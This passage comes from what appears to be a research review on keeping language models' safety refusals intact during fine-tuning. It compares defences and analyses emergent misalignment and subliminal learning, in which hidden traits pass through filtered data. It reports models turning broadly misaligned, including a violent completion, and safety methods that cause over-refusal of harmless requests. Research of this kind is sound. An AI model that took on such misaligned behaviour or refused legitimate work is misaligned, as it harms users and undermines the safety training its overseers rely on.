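| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

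EWC performed worst of the six methods. On mathematics it failed to prevent most of the damage to safety, and on code it preserved refusals but lost more than half of the new skill. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings for every task. If those included the penalty strength, the penalty was too weak for mathematics and too strong for code, and tuning it for each task might have helped. But no single strength would have suited both, whereas the methods that stored examples worked on all three tasks without such tuning.

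MagMax did better than EWC on mathematics but still fell short, possibly because it keeps the larger change to each weight regardless of the effect on refusals. If safety training moved a weight by 0.3 and fine-tuning brought the total change back to 0.1, MagMax restores 0.3. If fine-tuning instead increased the total change to 0.5, MagMax keeps 0.5.

LwF's success is harder to explain, because it uses no harmful requests during fine-tuning. It may have worked partly by limiting how much the model learned, since it had the lowest mathematics score. But with 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

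Alssum and colleagues then mixed in harmful examples as 10% of the new data. They dropped EWC, Refresh Learning and MagMax and added three methods designed for safety. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data, and Safe LoRA projects the finished update. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and on the new task, with a proximity penalty that limits drift in each phase.

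| Method, 10% harmful data | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |
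| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |

LwF has the lowest average, but its attack success rates exactly match those it had with harmless data. Two different training sets are unlikely to give identical results, so one set of figures may be a copying error. When harmful examples made up 20% of the mathematics data, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER and 3.9% for Lisa.

Alssum and colleagues rank DER first overall. Its attack success rate stayed below 5% even when 30% of the data was harmful, and was 3.5% on the mathematics task with only 50 stored examples. DER also gave the best balance of safety and mathematics performance on two other models. On Mistral-7B, it had an attack success rate of 7.1% and a mathematics score of 48.2%, compared with 12.5% and 36.6% for LwF. On Gemma-2B, Lisa had a lower attack success rate than DER (0.6% against 4.0%) but also a lower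 mathematics score (21.0% against 32.6%).

DER's safety came partly from refusing too much. Averaged over the three tasks, the DER models refused 13% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and the Lisa models refused 17%, compared with 2% for LwF and 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa is the method in this comparison most similar to L2-SP, but it also trains on safety examples, so we can't tell from its results how much the penalty contributed.

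### The safety basin

A proximity penalty can protect refusals only if the models near the starting weights θ₀ are safe. The 2024 paper *Navigating the Safety Landscape* coined the term "safety basin" for the region around a model's weights in which the model stays safe. To map the basin, researchers pick a random direction d, move the weights to θ₀ + αd for a range of α values, and measure the attack success rate at each point. The VISAGE score averages the safety margin over many such directions.

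According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety basins have sharp edges, so attack success stays low as the weights move some distance, then jumps. This seems to suit a norm-ball constraint, since any ball that fits inside the basin contains only safe models.

Safety under random weight changes is weak evidence of safety under fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites the original finding that random changes within the basin leave safety intact, while fine-tuning carries the weights out of it. *AsFT* (2025) found that the weights could move a long way within the basin along the line joining the unaligned model to the aligned one, but only a short way along a harmful direction. The paper therefore calls the basin narrow.

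A safety basin can be narrow in one direction and still look wide under random noise. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, and safety fails only when the weights move more than 0.1 in one direction. A random move of length 3 typically covers 3/√1,000, or about 0.095, in that direction, so the model usually stays safe. A move of only 0.11 entirely in that direction makes it unsafe. To guarantee safety, fine-tuning would have to keep the weights within a distance of at most 0.1 from where they started, which might leave too little room to learn the new task.

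High VISAGE scores should therefore not count as evidence that a model can withstand further training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for a Qwen2.5-7B model after restoring its safety, well above those of the other methods it tested, but VISAGE measures tolerance of random changes to the weights.

Harmless fine-tuning doesn't show an obvious point where refusals suddenly collapse either. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 of the 200 steps and 22 points by the end. Final compliance after LoRA ranged from 11% to 92%, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden one, although refusal of any single request may still fail suddenly.

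### Does safety have directions of its own?

If safety depended on a separate set of directions, a developer could block those and let the weights move freely in all others. *Safe LoRA* (2024) relies on this idea. For each layer, it subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned model's and treats the difference as the alignment direction. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects a layer's update onto the space this difference defines if the update and its projection are too dissimilar. It needs no data or further training. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses Fisher information to divide updates into a part critical to alignment and a part specific to the task. In a 30-layer model, it found the alignment-critical part mainly in layers 25 to 30 and the task-specific part in layers 12 to 20.

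*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* argues instead that no linear subspace separates safety from the rest of what a model has learned. It cites two earlier studies in which freezing the weights linked to safety failed to keep models safe. Safe LoRA's choice of direction is also a problem because it comes from the difference between a base model and its aligned version. That difference includes everything post-training taught, such as following instructions and answering in a certain style, not just refusals.

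If safety were fully separable from the new task, projection would preserve it without impairing learning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests of Safe LoRA bear on this. The table gives accuracy on the new task followed by the rate of harmful answers, both in per cent, for the most accurate version of each model.

| Model and new task | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
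| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

On mathematics, projection behaved as the separable view predicts, but on science it made both models less accurate and less safe. It also barely helped when Alssum and colleagues trained on sentiment data with harmful examples, where Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 72%. The alignment direction evidently contains something relevant to safety, but how much projection helps depends on the task.

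### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limits on weights cannot preserve safety unless there are limits on activations as well. A layer turns its input h into f(Wh), where f is a simple non-linear function. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW and h by Δh, then to first order Wh changes by

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

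Keeping ΔW small removes the second term, but the first can still be large if the input has shifted. Keeping activations steady on a sample of prompts removes the first term, but the changed weights can still alter the output on other prompts. Peng and colleagues conclude that neither constraint is enough alone.

Their case against activation limits is sound, but their case against weight limits has a gap. For a given prompt, the change in a layer's input, Δh, can be nonzero only if the weights of some earlier layer have changed. Suppose a network computes w₂w₁x, with both weights starting at 1. If only w₂ is frozen, training can still double w₁, which doubles the second layer's input and the final output. Freezing both weights keeps that input and output fixed. Limiting the weights of every layer therefore limits the activations too, although the limit may be loose. For example, a disturbance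 grows about 340-fold if each of 32 layers amplifies it by a factor of 1.2.

The argument also does not show that both constraints are necessary. Peng and colleagues derive an upper bound on the change in output and note that keeping the bound small requires small changes in both weights and activations. But the output can stay the same even when the bound is large, because the weight and activation terms can cancel. The output can also change in ways unrelated to refusal.

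The argument does apply to limits that cover only some of the weights, including their method, CWAC. In each layer it protects, CWAC restricts only the last matrix in the feed-forward block. It uses null-space projection, with harmful requests that the original model refuses as the old data. This confines updates to a "safety subspace", made up of the input directions that these requests hardly use. Training can still change the attention weights and the other feed-forward matrices, and this can change the inputs to the restricted matrix.

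The optimiser may also weaken the restriction, because CWAC's algorithm projects the gradient before AdamW divides each entry by a different number. For example, a projected gradient of (1, −1) doesn't change the output for the input (1, 1). If AdamW divides the entries by 1 and 0.1, the step becomes (1, −10), which does change it. Projecting the finished step, as the paper describes elsewhere, would avoid this problem.

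To limit changes in activations, Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They pick the 100 features most closely tied to refusals. Each fine-tuning batch includes harmful requests, and a penalty discourages the chosen features from departing from their original values. CWAC therefore uses safety data throughout training, as replay does.

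They fine-tuned four chat models on harmless data for sentiment, news topics and school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on the new tasks, then the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe. AsFT, which penalises movement away from the alignment direction, was the strongest competing method on most of the models.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
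|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 / 52.5 | 78.1 / 18.9 | 85.1 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.2 / 66.0 | 73.8 / 17.6 | 87.8 / 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 33.7 | 85.6 / 24.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.7 / 42.2 | 86.4 / 29.5 | 91.6 / 10.1 |

CWAC also kept the model safer than AsFT when the sentiment data included harmful examples. With 5% harmful data, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of requests under CWAC and 38.5% under AsFT. With 50%, the figures were 30.8% and 45.8%. The length of the update still mattered, though, even with its directions restricted. In a separate test at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, CWAC's harmful score reached 68%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning.

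The ablations test the central claim directly. The table shows harmful scores with each constraint alone and with both. Its averages are recalculated from the scores on the three tasks because two of the published averages don't match those scores.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Activations only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 19.6 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 19.7 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
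| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 31.9 | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 10.1 |

On three models, the weight constraint alone achieved more than 80% of the improvement of the full method, which adds an activation penalty. On Mistral-7B, it did better than the full method. Adding the penalty helped on the other three models and raised accuracy on the new tasks by 4 to 5 points on all four. These results support combining the two constraints, but not the claim that a weight constraint is insufficient by itself.

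Some of the figures should be treated with caution. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B has a harmful score of 66.0 in the main comparison but 52.2 in the ablations. This gap is larger than any between the weight constraint and the full method. Peng and colleagues also report that the Llama-2-7B chat model solved 71% of school mathematics problems after ordinary fine-tuning, while another group got 41% with the same model.

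### Limiting the rise in safety loss instead of distance

That group, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, sets no limit on distance. Their stated goal is to limit the damage itself:

minimise L_task(W₀ + ΔW) subject to L_safe(W₀ + ΔW) ≤ L_safe(W₀) + ε

Here L_safe is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, and ε is the largest rise in that loss a developer will accept. This rule lets the weights move any distance as long as L_safe rises by no more than ε.

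The paper's method, WSR-Tune, pursues this goal indirectly. It changes coordinates to make the part of the model worth freezing easier to isolate, then freezes that part. It never checks the safety loss during fine-tuning, so it does not guarantee that the loss stays within any chosen ε.

Suppose a unit has two weights, both equal to 1, and safety depends on its output for the input (1, 1), which is 2. Freezing the first weight doesn't protect this output, because training could lower the second to −1 and bring the output to 0. In rotated coordinates, the unit's two coefficients represent the sum and difference of the weights. Freezing the sum keeps the output at 2, even if the weights move to (3, −1), a distance of 2.8.

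For a real layer, WSR-Tune collects the activations H that safety examples produce and finds the eigenvectors U of HHᵀ. It uses these eigenvectors as new coordinates, in which the weights W become W̃ = WU. It then ranks the entries of W̃ by the size of the safety loss's gradient, freezes the top 10%, and trains the rest.

Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the length of an update, so L2-SP would behave the same in either set. The choice of coordinates matters for methods that treat weights one at a time, such as freezing or diagonal EWC, because a rotation can turn a group of correlated weights into a few important coefficients and many unimportant ones.

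Kim and colleagues measured attack success with direct harmful requests and three kinds of prompt designed to get around refusals. The table shows the average attack success rate, then accuracy on the new task. That task was competition mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B and school mathematics for the other models.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
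| Ordinary, all weights | 20.8 / 41.2 | 10.0 / 45.9 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 5.4 / 69.8 |
| SafeInstr | 13.6 / 38.4 | 5.8 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 14.0 | 8.5 / 70.9 |
| Lisa | 10.0 / 14.4 | 1.4 / 36.2 | 3.5 / 11.3 | 3.0 / 65.3 |
| AsFT | 5.3 / 19.7 | 0.9 / 28.4 | 3.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 36.6 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 1.4 / 49.6 | 5.6 / 13.7 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

Lisa and AsFT, the two methods that penalise movement of the weights, had some of the lowest attack success rates but usually learned much less. WSR-Tune was nearly as safe on the Llama-2 models and learned about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, or more. Kim and colleagues tested Lisa and AsFT at only one penalty strength each, so a weaker penalty might have given a better balance between safety and learning.

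On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA with no safety measures was simpler than WSR-Tune and did at least as well. It had an attack success rate of 5.8% and scored 25.3% on mathematics, nearly twice WSR-Tune's score. A LoRA version of WSR-Tune lowered the attack success rate to 4.2% and scored 24.0% on mathematics. Training all the weights seems to have been a poor baseline for this model.

The new coordinates may also matter less than the choice of what to freeze. In Llama-2-7B, freezing the 10% of ordinary weights with the largest safety gradients cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2% and left accuracy slightly higher at 40.4%. That reduction in attack success is more than 80% of WSR-Tune's. WSR-Tune also allows a second rotation, of a layer's outputs, which carries no information about safety. Two arbitrary choices of this rotation gave attack success rates of 8.4% and 8.2% instead of 6.9%, so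 details unrelated to safety could account for much of WSR-Tune's advantage over ordinary freezing. The gap between the two methods was larger in another test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where freezing 10% of the safety-relevant ordinary weights gave a rate of 34.0% and WSR-Tune gave 14.7%.

These experiments also give evidence on whether safety has its own subspace. With ordinary coordinates, the frozen entries covered 32% of the activation energy (the total squared size) on new safety examples and 29% on mathematics problems. With rotated coordinates, they covered 53% and 36%. Rotation therefore makes safety easier to isolate, but the directions used for safety still overlap heavily with those used for mathematics.

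### Preparing the model beforehand

All the methods so far require the person who fine-tunes the model to use them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the earlier safety training instead, so that ordinary fine-tuning does less harm later. They assume that fine-tuning will turn the model π into some other model Q whose outputs stay within a KL divergence ρ of π's, and they train π to keep its reward high for the worst such Q:

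maximise over π the minimum of E_Q[r] for KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

Here r is the reward, which is high when the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. Training also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the model's state before this stage. The worst Q shifts probability towards the answers with the lowest reward, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−r/λ). For a fixed λ, the problem then reduces to maximising

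−λ ln E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

A small λ corresponds to a large ρ and puts more weight on bad answers. As λ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward.

For example, suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but with λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.8 and the second about 0.32. Fine-tuning could easily make the second model's occasional bad answers more common, while the first model gives no bad answers. The method, FRPO, builds this objective into GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and adds no computation.

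Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, using either FRPO or GRPO, and then fine-tuned both versions on Alpaca or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. Mistral's safety still declined when it was fine-tuned on mathematics, but more slowly with FRPO than with GRPO. The FRPO version of Mistral still learned mathematics, with its score rising from 48.7% to 56.2%, compared with 48.4% to 55.5% for the GRPO version.

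FRPO also protected a skill unrelated to safety. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and then fine-tuning on code, a model trained with GRPO fell from 73.0% to 42.3% on a mathematics test, while one trained with FRPO fell only to 64.5%. The two models scored almost the same on code.

To choose ρ, they fine-tuned models under 48 combinations of data, learning rate and method. The models' outputs mostly diverged from the starting model's by between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. In these runs, safety generally declined as the divergence grew, and above 0.3 the models also stopped being helpful.

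However, a model can stay within the observed range of divergence and still lose a refusal completely. The formula's ρ applies to whole answers, whereas the observed figures are per token. A divergence of 0.3 per token adds up to 30 over a 100-token answer, and turning a 1% chance of complying with a request into a certainty requires only ln 100, or about 4.6. The case for FRPO therefore rests more on its experiments than on its worst-case formula.

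Sabbaghi and colleagues also compared FRPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which prepares a model for small changes in its weights instead of its outputs. GRPO with sharpness-aware minimisation preserved more safety after fine-tuning on mathematics than GRPO alone, but less than FRPO. They argue that a ball in weight space includes many changes that fine-tuning would never make, while a limit on KL divergence constrains behaviour directly. But they tried only the default radius of 0.05, and the benefit of sharpness-aware minimisation depends strongly on the radius.

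## Can proximity stop harmful data from spreading bad behaviour?

A KL penalty, which limits how much a model's outputs change, can keep harmful training data from spreading bad behaviour to unrelated topics, though it sometimes blocks useful learning too. No published study appears to have tested whether limiting the distance between weights, with L2-SP or a norm-ball constraint, would also work. Such a limit could even make the spread worse, since in a related case penalties on LoRA's weights made a hidden trait spread more strongly.

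### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 on secure code and another on code with security flaws. They had both complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on flawed code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun", although its fine-tuning data contained only code.

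Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the flawed training code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. Their model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

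Forgetting explains only a small part of how harmful data spreads bad behaviour. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on either good or bad answers in the same four subjects. The model gave misaligned replies to at most 1.3% of unrelated questions after training on good answers, compared with 4.0% to 26.3% after training on bad ones. It learned something from the bad answers and applied it too widely, and a method that protects old abilities doesn't necessarily prevent that.

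The effect is also less uniform than the early examples suggested. Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned with both random seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the training answers affected how easily a misaligned model could be made aligned again by further training.

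### Is the broad solution the smaller change?

A model trained on harmful legal advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about law. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to learn than a broad one. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's team found that general misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights, as measured by its norm, and is a more stable solution. Adding a KL penalty did produce a narrowly misaligned model, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

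A penalty on distance might favour the broad solution if that solution is closer to the starting weights. This is an inference from Soligo and colleagues' claim, not something they are reported to have tested. A small example shows when it would hold. Suppose two weights, s and l, start at 0. Raising s makes advice worse on every topic, while raising l makes only legal advice worse. The harm is 3s + l in legal answers and 3s in all others, and the training data push the legal harm towards 1.

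The purely narrow solution, s = 0 and l = 1, is at a distance of 1. The closest solution, s = 0.3 and l = 0.1, is at a distance of 0.32, but its harm on other topics is 0.9. A norm ball of radius 0.5 would therefore allow this broad solution and rule out the narrow one.

L2-SP would not lead to the narrow solution either. With strength α, training stops at s = 3/(10 + α) and l = 1/(10 + α). At α = 10, the harm is 0.5 on legal questions and 0.45 on others. Both are half what they would be without the penalty, so the harm spreads in the same proportion.

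Whether the penalty increases harm on other topics depends on where the weights would end up without it. Plain gradient descent goes directly to (0.3, 0.1) even without the penalty. Adam takes roughly equal steps in both weights, so it reaches (0.25, 0.25), where the harm on other topics is 0.75. A weak L2-SP penalty in the loss would then slowly pull the weights to about (0.3, 0.1) and raise that harm to 0.9.

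Real models don't follow this example closely. In it, harm on other topics grows in step with the lesson, so stopping early would reduce both equally. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code well before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that ended misaligned, the model had already learned at least 90% of the task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

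Stopping early and using a lower learning rate tend to keep the weights closer to where they started, so these results count against the idea that proximity favours the broad solution. They are not conclusive, because a checkpoint counted as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so a small effect could have been missed. Nadaf found signs of such an effect in Qwen2.5-14B, where the first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more when the model was trained on insecure code than when it was trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

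How well a model can learn the task without becoming misaligned may also depend on the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that had learned the data at least as well as another but was clearly less misaligned on general questions. In most cases, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. Bad financial advice resembles ordinary conversation more than code does, which may make it harder for a model to learn the advice without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

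Another experiment varied the rank of LoRA instead of the distance. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (FAR.AI, 2025) proposes that a tightly constrained model can't build new features for writing insecure code, so it amplifies an existing "persona" that would write such code. If so, misalignment should be highest at middling ranks, because a model can't learn the task when the rank is very low and has room to learn the specific skill when it is very high. Across 18 ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at around 50. But this is weak evidence, because the average rate of misalignment was only about 2% and most of the pattern came from two questions.

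Harmful behaviour may fade gradually with distance from the training topic, rather than being either broad or narrow. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful for closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment. If harm does fade gradually, a penalty might change how far it spreads without selecting either a broad or a narrow solution.

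### Defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The defences were:

- a KL penalty on the training text, with a strength of 0.1;
- LDIFS, the feature-matching penalty from Mukhoti and colleagues;
- preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less need to learn it, and removes it afterwards;
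- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and drops this instruction afterwards;
- replay of harmless instructions and answers, adding 5% to the training data, chosen either at random or by a selection rule.

The selection rule looks for answers that misaligned models find unusually hard to predict. It scores each answer by

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model

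An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5. The misaligned models had been trained on other subjects, so the rule did not require seeing the harmful data in advance. Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals, which were many of the top-scoring answers, because they made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

A judge model rated each reply, and coherent replies that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned replies to unrelated questions, then to questions on the training subject. A defence that only stops the spread would lower the first percentage without changing the second.

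| Defence | Code | Law | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| Feature matching | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
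| Random replay | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| Selected replay | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment on unrelated questions, but also 31% to 62% of the misalignment on the training subject. The remaining bad behaviour therefore seems more confined to the training subject, though the scoring threshold may exaggerate this difference. Weakening every harmful tendency by the same amount could lift most answers to unrelated questions above the threshold of 30 while leaving many answers on the training subject below it.

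Feature matching had almost no effect at the strengths Kaczér and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 1. Results hardly differed across that range, so the penalty was probably too weak. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises a smaller set of internal features, which its tests had linked to misalignment, and only when they move in the harmful direction. Even with this penalty, misalignment can return if training continues for long enough.

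Selected replay gave the best balance on the 7B model, where it stopped most of the spread and preserved learning on the subject itself. The results were less clear on Qwen2.5-32B, where the KL penalty allowed less spread than selected replay on three of the four subjects but again reduced learning on the subject itself. Random replay also beat selected replay on law and security. All these scores come from single runs. *Selective Generalization* reports that, with replay, the model overfitted to the alignment examples, and that giving those examples enough weight to prevent misalignment reduced performance on the new task.

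### What the KL penalty costs

A company can't tell in advance which customers have harmful data, so a defence must still let models learn harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. After training, the model solved 30% to 38% of the problems without a defence, but only 0% to 1% with the KL penalty, which was no better than before training. The penalty did no harm when the operators kept their usual meanings.

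A penalty with a strength of 0.1 should not stop the model from learning entirely. If the program averages the loss and the divergence in the same way, the training optimum still gives each correct token a probability of about 0.91, even if the starting model gave that token almost no probability. The penalty may therefore have been stronger than its coefficient suggests, in which case a weaker setting might have let the model learn.

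The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty, a small advantage that persisted over repeated runs. The penalty may have done damage with the swapped operators but not here because the operators contradict what the model knows, while learning to answer in Faroese adds to it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty of strength 0.1, but fell to 61.3% at a strength of 1.

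Kaczér and colleagues did not test a plain penalty on the distance between weights as a defence. All their runs applied a little weight decay to LoRA's matrices, but over a whole run it would have shrunk them by less than 0.1%.

### Restricting directions in weights and activations

Nadaf tested restrictions on direction, and they worked far better on activations than on weights. Before any fine-tuning, he had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers twice, once with the speaker introduced as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions, which he calls a persona subspace.

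Removing these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving bad advice on its training subject, so the method blocked the narrow behaviour as well as its spread.

Blocking the same directions in the weight gradients barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Restricting directions taken from the weight updates of three misaligned models lowered the rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. These runs trained fewer of the model's matrices than the activation runs did, so the comparison isn't exact.

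Nadaf also subtracted the persona component from finished updates, but this did not reduce misalignment. The component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, so a penalty on total distance would act mostly on the other 99.7%. Nadaf did not test that penalty or EWC, but EWC might do better in principle because it penalises movement more where the loss curves more sharply. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the directions shared by the misaligned models' updates as along random ones.

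### Subliminal learning

The closest test of a distance penalty involves a different kind of unwanted spread, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" copy of Qwen2.5-7B that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways.

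Regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too freely, strengthened this side effect, although it might be expected to block it. After training on 25,800 number lists, a student trained with LoRA at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Low rank is not a limit on distance, so the more relevant test is the one with penalties. Feng and colleagues trained students with high-rank LoRA on 10,000 lists and shrank both LoRA matrices, A and B, by a fixed fraction after every step. Depending on the settings, the fraction ranged from 0.05% to 20%, far more than ordinary weight decay. This keeps the update BA short, because

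‖BA‖ ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The penalty pulls the model toward its starting weights, because shrinking the two matrices also shrinks the update. Shrinking both by 10%, for example, shrinks the update by 19%. An L1 version, also tested, shrinks every entry by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero.

They repeated the test with phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists. The teacher favoured Catholicism, a filter removed every answer that referred to it, and the student was Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how often, in per cent, students named the teacher's favourite at the penalty strength that gave the most transfer. Each figure comes from a single run.

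| Trait and training method | No penalty | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, LoRA rank 128 | 0 | 78 | 80 |
| Catholicism, LoRA rank 256 | 26 | 52 | 38 |
| Catholicism, full fine-tuning | 14 | 21 | 19 |

With LoRA, the penalty turned a student with no sign of the trait into one that usually showed it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a hidden preference corresponds to a simple change in the student. A less restricted student can memorise 10,000 lists, while a restricted one has to learn something the lists have in common, and the teacher's preference for cats is a simple way to account for them. More data had a similar effect, since each new list makes memorising harder. With 500,000 lists, the student picked up the trait strongly at every rank they tested and with full fine-tuning.

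A KL penalty reduced the spread of emergent misalignment, even though the same reasoning might apply there, with "give bad advice" as the simple change. One possible reason is that harmful advice differs sharply from what the starting model would write, so learning it incurs a large penalty. The number lists come from the same model with one extra instruction, so a student can learn them with little change to its outputs. In a third setting, where students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Feng and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty increased the transfer of a hidden preference for owls.

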